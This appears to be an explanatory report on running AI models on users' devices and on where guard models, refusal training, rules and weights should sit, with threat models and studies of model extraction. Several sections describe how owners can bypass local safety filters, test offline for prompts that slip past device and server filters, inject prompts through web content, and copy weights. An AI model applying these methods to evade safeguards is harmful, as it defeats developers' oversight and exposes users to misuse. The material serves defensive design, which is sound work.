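# Where safety checks and model weights should run when AI models run on users' devices

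## What runs on the device when an AI model runs there?

Client-side inference means running an AI model on the user's own device, such as a phone, laptop or company workstation, instead of on the provider's server. Inference is the ordinary use of a finished model to produce an answer from a prompt. With most chatbots, the phone or browser sends the text to a data center and displays the reply. In client-side inference, the device stores the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, and does the arithmetic on its own processor. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so a developer who ships them has to decide which safeguards to ship with them and which to keep on a server.

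Island's *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), an engineering article from a company that makes a browser for businesses, gives the four usual reasons for running models on users' devices. The user's data need not leave the device, there is no wait for the network, the feature works offline, and the user's hardware does computation that the developer would otherwise pay for. Nalpas, Baheux and Klepper (2024) give a narrower reason in *When to choose client-side AI*. A service with end-to-end encryption, whose operator cannot read its users' messages, can still offer AI features if the model runs on the users' devices.

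The developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, call the privacy claim misleading, according to a web developer's article, *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, because the web page controls the prompts, can read the responses and can pass them on to third parties. They have a point, since running the model locally keeps the exchange from the model's provider but not from the website. Running locally may not reduce delay either. It removes the network trip, but the time to first token (the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer) also depends on how fast the device can process the prompt, and a server is usually faster. A small developer may not save money, because developers with fewer than two million first-time downloads pay no fees for calls to Apple's server model, according to Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework*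 (2026).

### Three ways for a model to reach the device

A web page can run any model the site chooses. The browser downloads the weights from the site and runs them through one of three interfaces. WebAssembly lets the page run compiled code on the main processor, and WebGPU lets it use the graphics processor. With WebNN, which is still experimental in Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome and Edge), the page describes the model's computation as a graph, and the browser passes that graph to the operating system's machine-learning library, which can also use a dedicated AI chip. Browsers don't share stored models between sites, so the user has to download the weights again for each site, even when two sites use the same model. Phone apps can also include their own models, in formats such as LiteRT or Core ML, as *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in its survey of attacks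 and defenses for AI on phones.

Alternatively, the browser or operating system supplies one model that many sites or apps share. Chrome does this with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Since version 148, released in May 2026, any web page in desktop Chrome can prompt it by default. Microsoft's Edge has used Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters (weights). In June, Microsoft (2026) was previewing a smaller replacement because many machines didn't meet Phi-4-mini's hardware requirements. Apple builds models into its operating systems and lets app developers use them. In October 2026, Opera added WebAI, an early version of a proposed standard. It supports Google's Gemma and, on Macs, Apple's own model, according to Mediasat's *Opera adds WebAI, letting websites run AI models locally* (2026).

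In the third arrangement, the user or the user's employer installs a model with open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. No website or browser maker acts as an intermediary. Playtech's *Un model AI de 26 de miliarde de parametri poate rula* reports an example in which a tester ran Google's Gemma 4 26B on a gaming PC with LM Studio, a program for downloading and running models, and then used it from an iPhone over the mobile network. The tester's PC acted as the server and did all the inference.

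These categories overlap somewhat. Phi-4-mini comes with Edge, but Microsoft also publishes its weights, so anyone can run the same model without Edge's software. Google has not published Gemini Nano, but its weights are in a file on the disk of every computer where Chrome has installed it. One program may also use both local and remote models. Sims notes in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that the AI mode in Chrome's address bar runs on Google's servers, while the browser's writing help runs on the local model.

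### How large these models are

Memory limits which models a device can run. Developers work within that limit through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. A model's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion weights therefore takes 54 GB at the usual 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) puts a good 4-bit build at 18 GB; practical builds tend to keep some parts at higher precision. PrismML, which sells heavily compressed models, went down to 1.125 bits per weight and reports a size of 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. That figure is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it doesn't measure how much capability the model loses through compression.

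Most models that ship with a device are much smaller. Apple's 2026 line has a standard on-device model with 3 billion parameters and, for its most capable hardware, a model with 20 billion parameters that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The larger model stays in flash storage, and the system loads the parts each prompt needs into working memory. Chrome runs a quick test of the graphics processor and then picks a variant of Gemini Nano, for example with 2 or 4 billion parameters, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). The installed model takes about 4 GB, and Chrome requires about 20 GB of free space to download it, according to Kerns's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). At the small end, the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) compares eight language models of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 billion parameters on a tablet and a phone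 chip.

Devices also run many models that are less visible than language models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counted 320 model files on a single device with iOS 26.1. Chromium lists around 70 tasks for small local models or simple rules, including detecting phishing and scams. Its model for predicting whether a user will accept a site's notifications takes up 31 KB. On-device classifiers that protect the user predate on-device general-purpose models, which can write harmful text as well as useful text.

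### The parts that bear on safety

A language model in a product comes with other parts around it, and each of them can affect what the user finally sees.

| Component | What it does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with their refusal training | Produce the answer; refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests | Apple gives its models alignment training in many languages |
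| System prompt | Instructions that the software places ahead of the user's text | Chrome downloads its prompt templates for summarizing as a separate file (Island) |
| Input and output guard models | Separate classifiers that label a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe | Apple uses guardrail models for particular languages |
| Rules and thresholds | Word lists and fixed conditions, and the score at which a classifier's verdict takes effect | Chrome shows a quieter notification request if its model rates the user "very unlikely" to accept (Island) |
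| Logs | Records of prompts, answers and blocked requests | Edge can write debugging logs on the user's machine (Microsoft's *Prompt API*) |
| Updates | Replace any of the other parts | Chrome looks for a new Gemini Nano when the browser starts (Google) |
| Accounts and permissions | Settle who may use the model, and how much | In Opera each website must ask the user first (Mediasat) |

"Guardrails" is the common word for the checks that a platform applies to a model's inputs and outputs, including both guard models and rules. Refusal training changes the model's own weights, the numbers that produce its answers, so every copy of those weights includes it. A guard model has separate weights and has no effect unless a program calls it and acts on the result.

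These parts can go in three places. The simplest is the device's ordinary storage and memory, where other software with enough privileges can reach them. The second is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. The third is a server. Huang and colleagues note that inference may run wholly inside a TEE, wholly outside it, or partly in each.

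A TEE is of little use to a distant developer without attestation, which proves that the TEE is really there. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The developer checks the signature before sending anything secret, such as the key that unlocks a file of weights. Attestation can also protect the user. In an attested cloud, the server proves to the user's device what software it runs, and its design keeps even its operator from reading users' data. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs the company's larger models. Apple promises that the service stores no prompts and that independent researchers can verify this.

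Where a model runs determines what an attacker can access. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like a person typing into a chatbot. Someone with white-box access can also read the weights and the values the model computes while producing an answer. Both kinds of access can exist on one laptop. A web page that calls Gemini Nano through Chrome has black-box access, while the laptop's owner has the model file and may be able to get white-box access.

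### One request, from typing to display

Suppose someone writing to their landlord on a webmail page in Chrome presses a button to make the email firmer. The page uses Gemini Nano to do this.

Some safeguards apply before the model runs. The device must first download the weights from Google's server, and a server in that position can require an account or refuse a device. The browser then enforces permissions on the device. Opera is stricter than Chrome because it requires every site to ask for permission. In Chrome, according to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, any page can prompt the model without further consent once the model has been downloaded.

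The page's code then joins the user's text to a system prompt on the device, where the owner can read that code. The site could compose the system prompt on its server, but the prompt would still have to reach the local model, and it would arrive in readable form unless the model ran inside a TEE that could decrypt it.

Now the input checks can run, perhaps starting with a word list, which takes almost no computation, followed by a guard model. Both could run in ordinary memory, in a TEE or on a server. A server check requires sending the letter, or at least a digest of it, off the device, and the button stops working offline. A check inside a TEE is hard to tamper with, but software outside the TEE can skip it, so the user can bypass the check unless the TEE also holds something the user needs, such as the weights.

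During inference, the software cuts the text into tokens (short pieces of words), turns these into numbers and runs them through the weights on the graphics processor or the main processor. Chrome does this in a separate process with no network access, so that a malicious prompt that exploits a bug cannot easily reach anything else. Refusal training, when it works, takes effect at this step. The weights may be in ordinary memory or, in whole or part, in a trusted execution environment (TEE). If the weights are on a server instead, inference for that request no longer runs on the device. An app can switch to a server partway through a conversation. Apple's framework, for example, lets a session move from the on-device model to Private Cloud Compute with its history.

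An output check can run in the same three places as an input check, but streaming complicates it. Microsoft's interface for Edge, like Chrome's, can return the whole answer at once or stream it as the model produces it. If the page streams the answer, the first words appear on the screen before a guard model can judge the full text. The software must then either check fragments as they arrive or hold the text back, and holding it back loses some of the speed that was a reason for running the model locally.

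Finally, the page receives the answer as plain text and displays it. The page may also store the text or send it elsewhere, and the WebKit developers' objection applies here. A log of the exchange can stay on the device, where the provider learns nothing from it, or go to a server, which then receives the user's words. The model's output may also be a request to use a tool, and Apple's *Foundation Models* framework allows tools that search local or online databases. An online search leaves the device, and whoever runs the database can inspect and refuse it.

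## Whom is each safety check meant to stop?

The same safety check on a device tends to work when the person who controls the device wants it there and fail when they don't. So a developer has to work out who would try to get past a check before choosing where to run it.

| Purpose of the check | Who controls the machine | What that person wants | Who tries to get past the check |
|---|---|---|---|
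| Protect the user, as scam warnings and blurred images do | The user | To avoid the scam or the image | The scammer or the sender |
| Stop the user from misusing the model | The user | An answer that the developer doesn't want the model to give | The user |
| Stop an outsider's text or image from misdirecting the model | The user | A model that does what the user asked | The outsider |
| Stop a rival or criminal from copying the weights | The rival or criminal, on a device of their own | The weights | The rival or criminal |

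The person using a device doesn't always control it. Administrators decide which programs run on a company laptop, and a parent may lock the settings on a child's phone. A safety check on the device can then stop the employee or child, at least until they get around the lock or use another device.

### Checks that the user wants

Someone who gets a scam warning has no reason to delete the program that produces it. People also seem to leave a filter alone when it doesn't block something they want. In a 2022 trial with 100,000 users, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, hid some reported comments from half of them by default and gave that half a switch to show the comments. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports that users chose to see everything in under 1% of the instances in which the switch appeared. The filter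 ran on the platform rather than on users' devices, though, and some users may not have noticed the switch.

That leaves the scammer, who can't turn off the check on the user's phone. But the scammer can install the same browser and test pages on it until one gets past the check, and nobody else will see the failed attempts.

Chrome's on-device phishing classifier shows how much an outsider can learn this way. For *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024), Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues compiled Chromium's source code, reverse-engineered the classifier and tested it on real phishing sites. It detected 14% of them, and attackers could easily evade it by changing a page's content. The data end in April 2023, so the figure doesn't describe Chrome today. The researchers still consider such a classifier a useful complement to Google's server-side blocklist, which is accurate but slow.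 They cite estimates that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before the list blocks it. The classifier checks the page when the user opens it and reports suspicious pages to Google, which can then add them to the list for everyone. A check that misses most attacks can still be worth having if the user wants it and another defense backs it up.

### Checks on the user

Security engineers have an old rule against making the client enforce a server's policy. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, lists violations as *CWE-602*, which covers products whose server relies on the client for a mechanism meant to protect the server. In one example, a server accepts commands to log in and to change an address. The client sends the address command only after a successful login, so the server doesn't check that the user has logged in. An attacker can remove the login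 step from the client and send the address command alone. MITRE's remedy is to repeat on the server every security check that the client performs.

The same reasoning applies to a user who wants to misuse a local model. This user owns the machine that runs the guard model and can delete the program's call to it, just as a user can remove the login step.

CWE-602 explains why the filter is weak, but MITRE's remedy is harder to apply to purely local software. The attacker in the example needs the server because it holds the address. Someone who wants a local model to write a threatening letter doesn't need a server, because the prompt, the weights and the answer are all on the laptop. The developer has nowhere to repeat the check unless requests also have to pass through a server, which defeats much of the purpose of running the model locally. Unless the developer locks the weights and the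 filter together in a TEE, the filter stops only people who don't try to remove it.

The rule matters much less when the user wants the check. A scam warning, for example, protects the user, not the server, so it falls outside MITRE's definition. A developer who refused on principle to put any safety check on the device would be applying the rule to cases it wasn't written for.

### Checks on text and images from outsiders

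A model that summarizes web pages or emails reads text that strangers wrote, and a stranger can include instructions aimed at the model instead of the reader. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user wants a check against prompt injection to work and will leave it running, so the stranger can't just delete the check.

Huang and colleagues sort attackers on phone AI by what they can access: the input, the stored model or the running computation. They consider it a strong and less practical assumption that an attacker controls the input, because users normally decide what goes into the model. That seems right for an app that classifies the user's own photos, but less so for a language model in a browser, where an attacker can write the page the model reads and only has to get the user to open it.

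They consider attacks on the stored model more practical, because an attacker can analyze it on their own installation. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need the exact model. In one attack they describe, the attackers built close substitutes from the public models that many app developers adapt, then used the substitutes to craft misleading inputs that worked against 38 of 53 Android apps.

A check on the device can stop careless attempts at prompt injection, but a patient outsider can test attacks against it offline for as long as they like. If the check exists only on a server, the attacker has to test by sending requests, which the operator can see and limit. A developer who relies on a device check should assume that some injected instructions will get through and restrict what the model can do next, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends an email.

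### Checks against copying

A content filter is irrelevant to someone who wants to copy the weights, because that person doesn't have to ask the model anything. Only encryption, disguised file formats and protected hardware hinder them. They can work on a device they own, with no time limit, may choose the most weakly protected device that can run the model, and need to succeed only once. Huang and colleagues caution that storing a model locally doesn't make it trivial to steal, since custom encryption and unusual formats can make it hard to find and reconstruct. The resulting delay may be enough for a commercial developer that expects to release a better model in a few months.

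Copying the weights also removes some checks against misuse. The copy keeps its refusal training but runs without any guard model or rule list that came with the original app. If the developer has already published the weights, theft is no longer a concern, but the developer also can't force a filter on everyone who runs the model.

### What two filters stop together

Where the filters run matters. Suppose, for example, that a filter on the device stops 90% of harmful requests and a filter on the server stops 95%. If their misses are independent, the server filter misses 5% of the 10% that get past the device filter, so 0.5% of all harmful requests get past both.

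| Harmful requests that pass (illustrative) | With the server filter | Without the server filter |
|---|---|---|
| Device filter running | 0.5% | 10% |
| Device filter switched off | 5% | 100% |

The device and server filters together let through a tenth as much as the server filter alone, but only for users who keep the default settings. Once a user switches off the device filter, only the server filter is left, and without one everything passes.

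The 0.5% depends on independence, which is a generous assumption. If a strangely worded request fools one filter, it may well fool the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that see the same input:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each filter misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.065. A correlation of 0.2 raises the share that passes both filters from 0.5% to 1.8%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 3.1%. With these miss rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.69. At that point the device filter misses everything the server filter misses, so 5% passes both and the device filter adds no protection, though it may still reduce the server's load.

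Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked seven safeguards around two older open-weight models. They recorded which harmful requests they could get past each safeguard, and compared the results with two separate runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. Those two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and the researchers couldn't show that any pair of safeguards differed from that level. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered whatever filter is in place. The 0.62 figure can't be used in the formula, because the formula needs both filters to see the same prompt and the attacker wrote different prompts for each safeguard. But the experiment doesn't support simply multiplying miss rates. Estimates built from safeguards measured one at a time were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. Adding filters also led to more refusals of harmless prompts,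 and the estimate for the full stack was again too low, at 60% against a measured 83%.

Miss rates also vary widely. In the same experiments, a guard model let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another, even though the second attack had a thirtieth of the search budget. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guard model's accuracy was 85.3% on the full test set but 33.8% on new prompts that didn't come from public datasets. A developer who takes the 95% in the earlier example from a public benchmark may be far too optimistic.

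Using two different models may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. These were general models answering exam questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about filters.

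An adversary can also deliberately get both filters to miss the same requests. If the device filter is a smaller version of the server filter, the device's owner can search offline for requests that it misses, then send only those to the server, which may miss them too. When a check is meant to stop hostile users, this is a reason to use a server filter that differs from the one on the device, and to test the two together on the same attacks.

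### Toxic comments: a device check with a server behind it

Google's advice on toxic comments combines the two kinds of filter. In *Part 1* of a guide for web developers, Nalpas (2024) proposes running a small classifier in the browser while someone writes a comment, as a "first line of defense". Because a malicious user with some knowledge of web pages may disable the classifier, and because no such system is fully accurate, Nalpas strongly recommends a second review on the server.

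The demo in Nalpas's *Part 2* (2024) uses a 111 MB classifier that typically takes less than half a second on a mid-range phone. When the user stops typing, the classifier scores the comment from 0 to 1 on several labels, such as insult or threat, and the page shows a warning if any score is above 0.9. The user can still post even if the classifier has flagged the comment or hasn't loaded yet. The page doesn't praise comments that pass, because the classifier misses some toxic ones. A user would gain very little by removing this check, since it only shows a hint.

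MITRE says a client-side check is still useful in three ways when the server has to repeat it, and all three apply here. The check gives the user quick feedback. It also reduces the server's work, though MITRE expects the reduction to be small. Nalpas hopes that users will rephrase some comments and that the browser's flags will help moderators decide what to review first. Finally, the check can reveal tampering. If the page sends its score with the comment, and the server runs the same classifier and gets a very different score, someone has probably altered the page. Because the page can be altered, the server should still do its own review when the browser reports that a comment is harmless.

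For the server review, Nalpas suggests Perspective, a free toxicity classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so sites that use it need a replacement.

### Does a removable check still deter people?

Most people who ask a model for something they shouldn't have probably won't edit software to get it. If so, a filter that any expert can remove still prevents a good deal of casual misuse, and leaving it out because it isn't secure would be a mistake.

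The best evidence for this comes from a check that was even easier to get past. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial with 219,052 Twitter users who had drafted an offensive reply. Half of them saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply before posting, and they could send it unchanged with one click. Users sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, revised 22% and canceled 9%. Only about a third of the revisions made the reply less offensive. The prompted group sent 6% fewer offensive replies than the other group, with no significant change in total replies.

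The prompt also affected people who often wrote such replies. Those who went on to draft five or more canceled the first one about as often as those who drafted only one, around 11% of the time. But people got used to the prompt and became more likely to send the reply anyway each time they saw it.

This supports the counter-view only modestly. Twitter's users were about to say something in public, often in anger, and a pause may do more to stop them than to stop someone privately asking a model for instructions. But a filter that blocks the answer is a bigger obstacle than a prompt that still lets users tweet, so the 6% could understate such a filter's effect.

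The benefit also depends on what share of harmful requests comes from people who remove the filter, which isn't the same as the share of users who remove it. Suppose the illustrative device filter has no server filter behind it, and half of all harmful requests come from people who have switched it off. Then 55% of harmful requests pass, compared with 100% without the filter. But the remaining requests come disproportionately from the people who tried hardest, and they may be the ones the developer most wanted to stop. They don't all need to know how to remove a filter, because once one person publishes an altered copy of the program, the others only have to download it.

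## What can the owner of a device see, copy and change?

Someone can remove an app's filter and publish the modified app by changing only the program around the model, without reading or altering the model's weights. Copying a model, altering it and ignoring its output are different problems, and a defense against one may not prevent the others.

Suppose a laptop has a guard model that rates a certain prompt unsafe. If the owner copies the guard model's weights, the developer has lost confidentiality. If the owner edits the weights so that the model rates the prompt safe, the developer has lost integrity. If the owner alters the program so that it passes the prompt to the language model despite the unsafe rating, the developer has lost enforcement. Encryption can hinder the copying, and a digital signature can reveal the edited weights. Neither protects enforcement, because the owner can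 alter the program without changing the weights file.

Huang and colleagues include confidentiality, integrity, availability (the model keeps running at a usable speed) and accountability (a developer can show that a copy found elsewhere is theirs) among the goals of a defense. They don't include enforcement, which is understandable in a survey mostly about theft and sabotage, but this leaves out the easiest way to defeat a filter meant to restrain the user.

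### What each stage exposes

Huang and colleagues divide an on-device AI system into four layers. The input interface collects text or images and converts them into the model's input format. The model artifact is the stored model, including its weights, structure and related data such as its vocabulary. The runtime loads the artifact and does the computation. Hardware isolation, if the device supports it and the app uses it, keeps some or all of that computation in a TEE. None of the layers covers the ordinary app code that acts on the model's output, for example by blocking an answer or blurring an image.

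| Stage | What the owner may find there | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Files on disk | Weights, structure and vocabulary, unless the developer encrypted them | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Memory while the model runs | Decrypted weights | Confidentiality |
| Intermediate values | The numbers that one part of the model passes to the next, and the exact score | Confidentiality |
| Rules and thresholds | Word lists, and the score at which the filter acts | Integrity |
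| Code that acts on the verdict | The instruction to block, blur or warn | Enforcement |

Encryption protects model weights while they are sent to the device and stored on its disk. But the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so a readable copy is normally in memory during that time, unless the computation takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

Intermediate values can help someone evade a check, because the exact score behind a yes-or-no verdict shows how close an input came to the threshold. They can also reveal something about the weights and the user's input. The owner already knows the input, but malware on the same phone may not, so the owner has as much reason as the developer to want these values hidden.

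Thresholds and rules can be the easiest parts to read. Apple's SMS filter separates promotional messages from transactional ones, such as delivery notices. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* reports that the thresholds for the US-English version were in a readable file on the test device. A message counts as promotional if it scores 0.85 or higher. The file's lists of extra rules were empty, so anyone who reads it can tell that the model has no rule-based check behind it.

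Huang and colleagues' survey considers it practical for attackers to observe or interfere with a model's computation on their own devices, but harder on another person's phone or against hardware isolation. An owner who wants to get past a filter combines the survey's three types of attacker, with control of the input, the stored model and the running computation. Most of the survey's doubts about practicality concern reaching someone else's device, so hardware isolation is the only serious obstacle left for this owner.

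### How many models can outsiders read?

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large count of apps that protect their models, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) didn't encrypt their models. Only 26% of the apps with on-device models on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 66% in the larger of the two Chinese stores. The paper didn't count disguised file formats as protection, because a disguise makes a model harder to understand but doesn't stop anyone from running it.

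The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from apps running on their own phones. The abstract reports success with 66% of the apps that used protection. That figure is easy to misread, because they tried 82 apps and got the machine-learning feature to run in only 29. Some of the others required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, or 22% of the 82. Their failure to run the other apps is little evidence that the encryption worked, since a local customer could have started many of them. Developers often reuse models, and the 18 recovered models were in 347 apps.

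Sun and colleagues contacted 12 of the companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two of them said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for hardware support.

Four years later, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, repeated both steps on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onward. These contained 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. Using the 2020 study's detection tool, they could read 49% of all the models but only 34% of the distinct ones, because developers reused unprotected models more. Each unprotected model appeared about eight times on average, compared with about four for each protected model. The 2020 study's 41% is a share of apps, so it can't be compared directly with these figures, but Nayan and colleagues report that the readable share kept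 rising within their own collection.

The researchers had much less success recovering encrypted models than the 2020 study did. They found only 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that the older study's recovery tool could handle. They tried 10 at random and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool or never ran their model, others required a registration that the researchers couldn't complete, and the tool handled newer formats poorly. Ten models is a tiny sample, and a determined attacker would try more than one aging tool, but the result is still a useful correction to the 66%.

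Nayan and colleagues found a similar gap between research and practice in defenses. They gave two graduate students up to a week to get each published project with available code working. Attacks on app packages and defenses of those packages were the easiest to reproduce, while projects that dealt with memory or special hardware were much harder. One defense that keeps part of the model in a TEE took so much manual work that they reproduced its published examples but couldn't try it on the models they had collected.

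Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker who copies a model still has to work out what its inputs and outputs mean before using it. This seems a modest obstacle, since Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81% of the apps they studied contained models an attacker could use directly.

Encryption therefore helps somewhat, mainly by preventing anyone from collecting models in bulk. But a company deciding whether to ship a valuable model should plan for its most persistent attacker, who will have more than a week to work on it.

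### Apple's own models

A phone's operating system can contain models too. The Apple census catalogued 1,137 model files and bundles from six operating-system images and two devices, and found weights stored as plain numbers in 368 of them (32%).

The researchers call this a lower bound because their program sampled only part of each file. The remaining 68% shouldn't be assumed to be encrypted, since the researchers read many of those files with other programs and recognized no encryption in any of the formats they examined. However, in 43 of the 281 weight files they classed as readable, every number in the sample was the same, which is weak evidence that the file holds learned weights. The total also includes copies of the same model from different systems, so the 32% isn't a share of distinct models.

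*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* gives no count of safety filters among the 320 model files on the test device. The clearest example is the SMS filter, which accounts for 6 of the files. Most of the others do jobs such as generating speech, ranking search results and managing power. The findings show that Apple doesn't generally hide its small models, but they can't show how well Apple protects the filters that matter most for safety.

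Nearly all the evidence in these three studies comes from small models. The largest recovered model that Sun and colleagues list was 20 MB, while Chrome's local language model takes about 4 GB. Huang and colleagues say that research has focused on image classifiers and barely examined generative models on phones. The evidence applies fairly well to small filters, which are also classifiers.

### Altering a model, or ignoring it

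Apple protects its models from changes mainly with the sealed system volume, a read-only part of storage that the device verifies at startup. The census found no further check on a model's weights when software loads the model. On an ordinary iPhone, an attacker with full administrator rights could read the models but couldn't rewrite the sealed ones.

The researchers got further on a virtual iPhone whose startup protections they had disabled. They changed 16 bytes in a model that helps choose how to present suggestions, which changed its prediction for seven of eight test inputs. The whole weight file was only 208 bytes long, though. In a large model, the attacker has to find the few weights that matter and change them without spoiling the model's ordinary behavior, which Huang and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for attackers.

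The researchers decided not to report the missing weight check to Apple, because exploiting it requires control of the device. They did report that one of Apple's models crashes any app that loads it, and Apple replied that this "does not cross a security boundary". Both judgments make sense when the aim is to protect the owner, since someone who spoils the suggestions on their own phone harms nobody else. They don't apply to a filter meant to restrain the owner, who already controls the device.

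The researchers' proposed remedy, comparing each model file with a known fingerprint when it loads, has the same limit. It would catch malware that can write to the file but can't alter the program that makes the comparison. An owner with enough control can get past the check by altering both the file and the program.

Some developers go further and tie a model to its app. MMGuard, one of the systems in Huang and colleagues' survey, makes a stolen model useless without the app's key and stops the app from running an altered one. It added 449 milliseconds to startup on average and worked automatically for 37 of 43 apps. But its checks run in software on the phone, and Huang and colleagues note that the owner can take such software apart and change it.

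Getting around enforcement takes less knowledge of AI than any of this, because the owner only has to change the ordinary software that acts on the filter's score. None of the three studies measured how many apps are vulnerable to this. Their figures on encryption can't be used as an estimate, because encrypting a filter doesn't by itself stop the owner from changing that software.

Developers should decide which protections to add first based on whether the filter restrains the owner or protects them. If it restrains the owner, hiding its weights is a poor first step unless something also forces the program to act on the filter's output. If it protects the owner, enforcement is at little risk, and the developer should worry more about malware that alters the model and outsiders who study it.

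### Testing a filter in private

A rival copies a translation model in order to use it. Someone who copies a filter usually wants to find out what it misses.

Offline testing is unlimited and private, and it can be very fast. One of Apple's SMS classifiers took about 13 milliseconds to label an ordinary message on the researchers' test device, so one device could test about 6.6 million messages a day. If a server had a hypothetical limit of 1,000 requests per account per day, one account would need 18 years to run that many tests.

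An owner with white-box access to a filter can read its weights and work out which features of an input raise or lower the score, while one with only black-box access has to guess what to try next. Encrypting the weights therefore slows the search for inputs that get past the filter but doesn't end it, because the owner can still run the filter as many times as they like.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) showed that they could extract the model from an Android service that detects sensitive images and bypass its detection.

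The damage can spread when many apps share a model. In the 2020 study, 81 apps used the same commercial model for liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Lenders and banks use such models to verify customers. An attacker who finds a weakness through one app may be able to use it against the other 80, even if their developers made no mistakes.

On a server, the operator can count requests and slow down or ban an account that sends too many. Nayan and colleagues seem too optimistic when they write that defenders can easily spot malicious queries by their frequency, location and similarity to one another. In their own survey, one detector that looks for unusual patterns in a series of queries often reached 100% accuracy in tests, but a later attack could escape that kind of monitoring.

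Those experiments were also about people who copy a model by collecting its answers, which can take around 10,000 queries. Someone looking for a single harmful prompt that gets past the safety checks may need far fewer, and would be harder to notice. The server's advantage depends on how many attempts the attacker needs and how easily they can open new accounts.

Nayan and colleagues add that heavy querying on a device noticeably increases its power use, so a defender may detect and stop it. This could help against malware on someone else's phone, but not against an attacker who owns the phone.

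### What outsiders can learn from a readable filter

The access that helps an attacker also lets outsiders check a company's filter without asking the company. The census researchers wrote ten phishing messages and ran them through Apple's SMS classifiers, which labeled eight or nine of them as transactional. They concluded that in practice the filter catches promotions and not phishing. They didn't check where the messages would end up in a real inbox, and ten messages are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is still useful to a user who assumed that the filter catches phishing.

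The researchers also compared versions for different languages. The Indian-English version correctly labeled all 20 test messages, while one Brazilian-Portuguese version correctly labeled only 55%. This doesn't show that Brazilian users are worse off, because the researchers apparently gave both versions the same messages, so at least one model may have been judging text in a language it wasn't built for. They also ran the test on a Mac instead of a phone. The comparison is more useful as an example of what an audit could look for than as a finding about Apple.

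An auditor with a local copy has some advantages over one who tests a server. The copy stays the same between tests, so others can repeat the work, and the auditor can compare it with the updated version. Findings can also apply to more than one product. All 22 models that the researchers recovered in one format from the iPad's system were byte-for-byte identical to the iPhone's.

Having a model's weights isn't always enough to reproduce what it does on a device. The researchers couldn't find the component that the US-English SMS filter uses to turn a message into numbers. They had to build a substitute, so their results for that version may not match what the filter does on a phone.

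These benefits are a good argument for leaving the model readable when a filter protects the user, especially since attackers can test it anyway. The argument is weaker for a filter that restrains the user, because people can learn from a published word list exactly what to avoid typing. A developer could give selected auditors a private copy of that filter, but the auditors would need the developer's permission, which nobody needed to test Apple's SMS filter.

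## Can model weights be shipped without becoming readable?

A scam filter can stay readable with little harm to the people it protects. A developer who has paid to train a language model has more to lose, because anyone who can read the weights can run the model without the developer's app, accounts or filters. To ship the model and keep its weights secret, the developer needs the device to compute with numbers that its owner can't see.

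### Encrypting or disguising the file

Encrypting the weights file is the simplest protection, and many apps don't do it. For the model to work offline, the decryption key must be on the device, where the device's owner can look for it inside the app. Even without the key, the owner can copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs.

Homomorphic encryption would avoid this problem, since it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, note that it slows inference considerably, particularly on phones.

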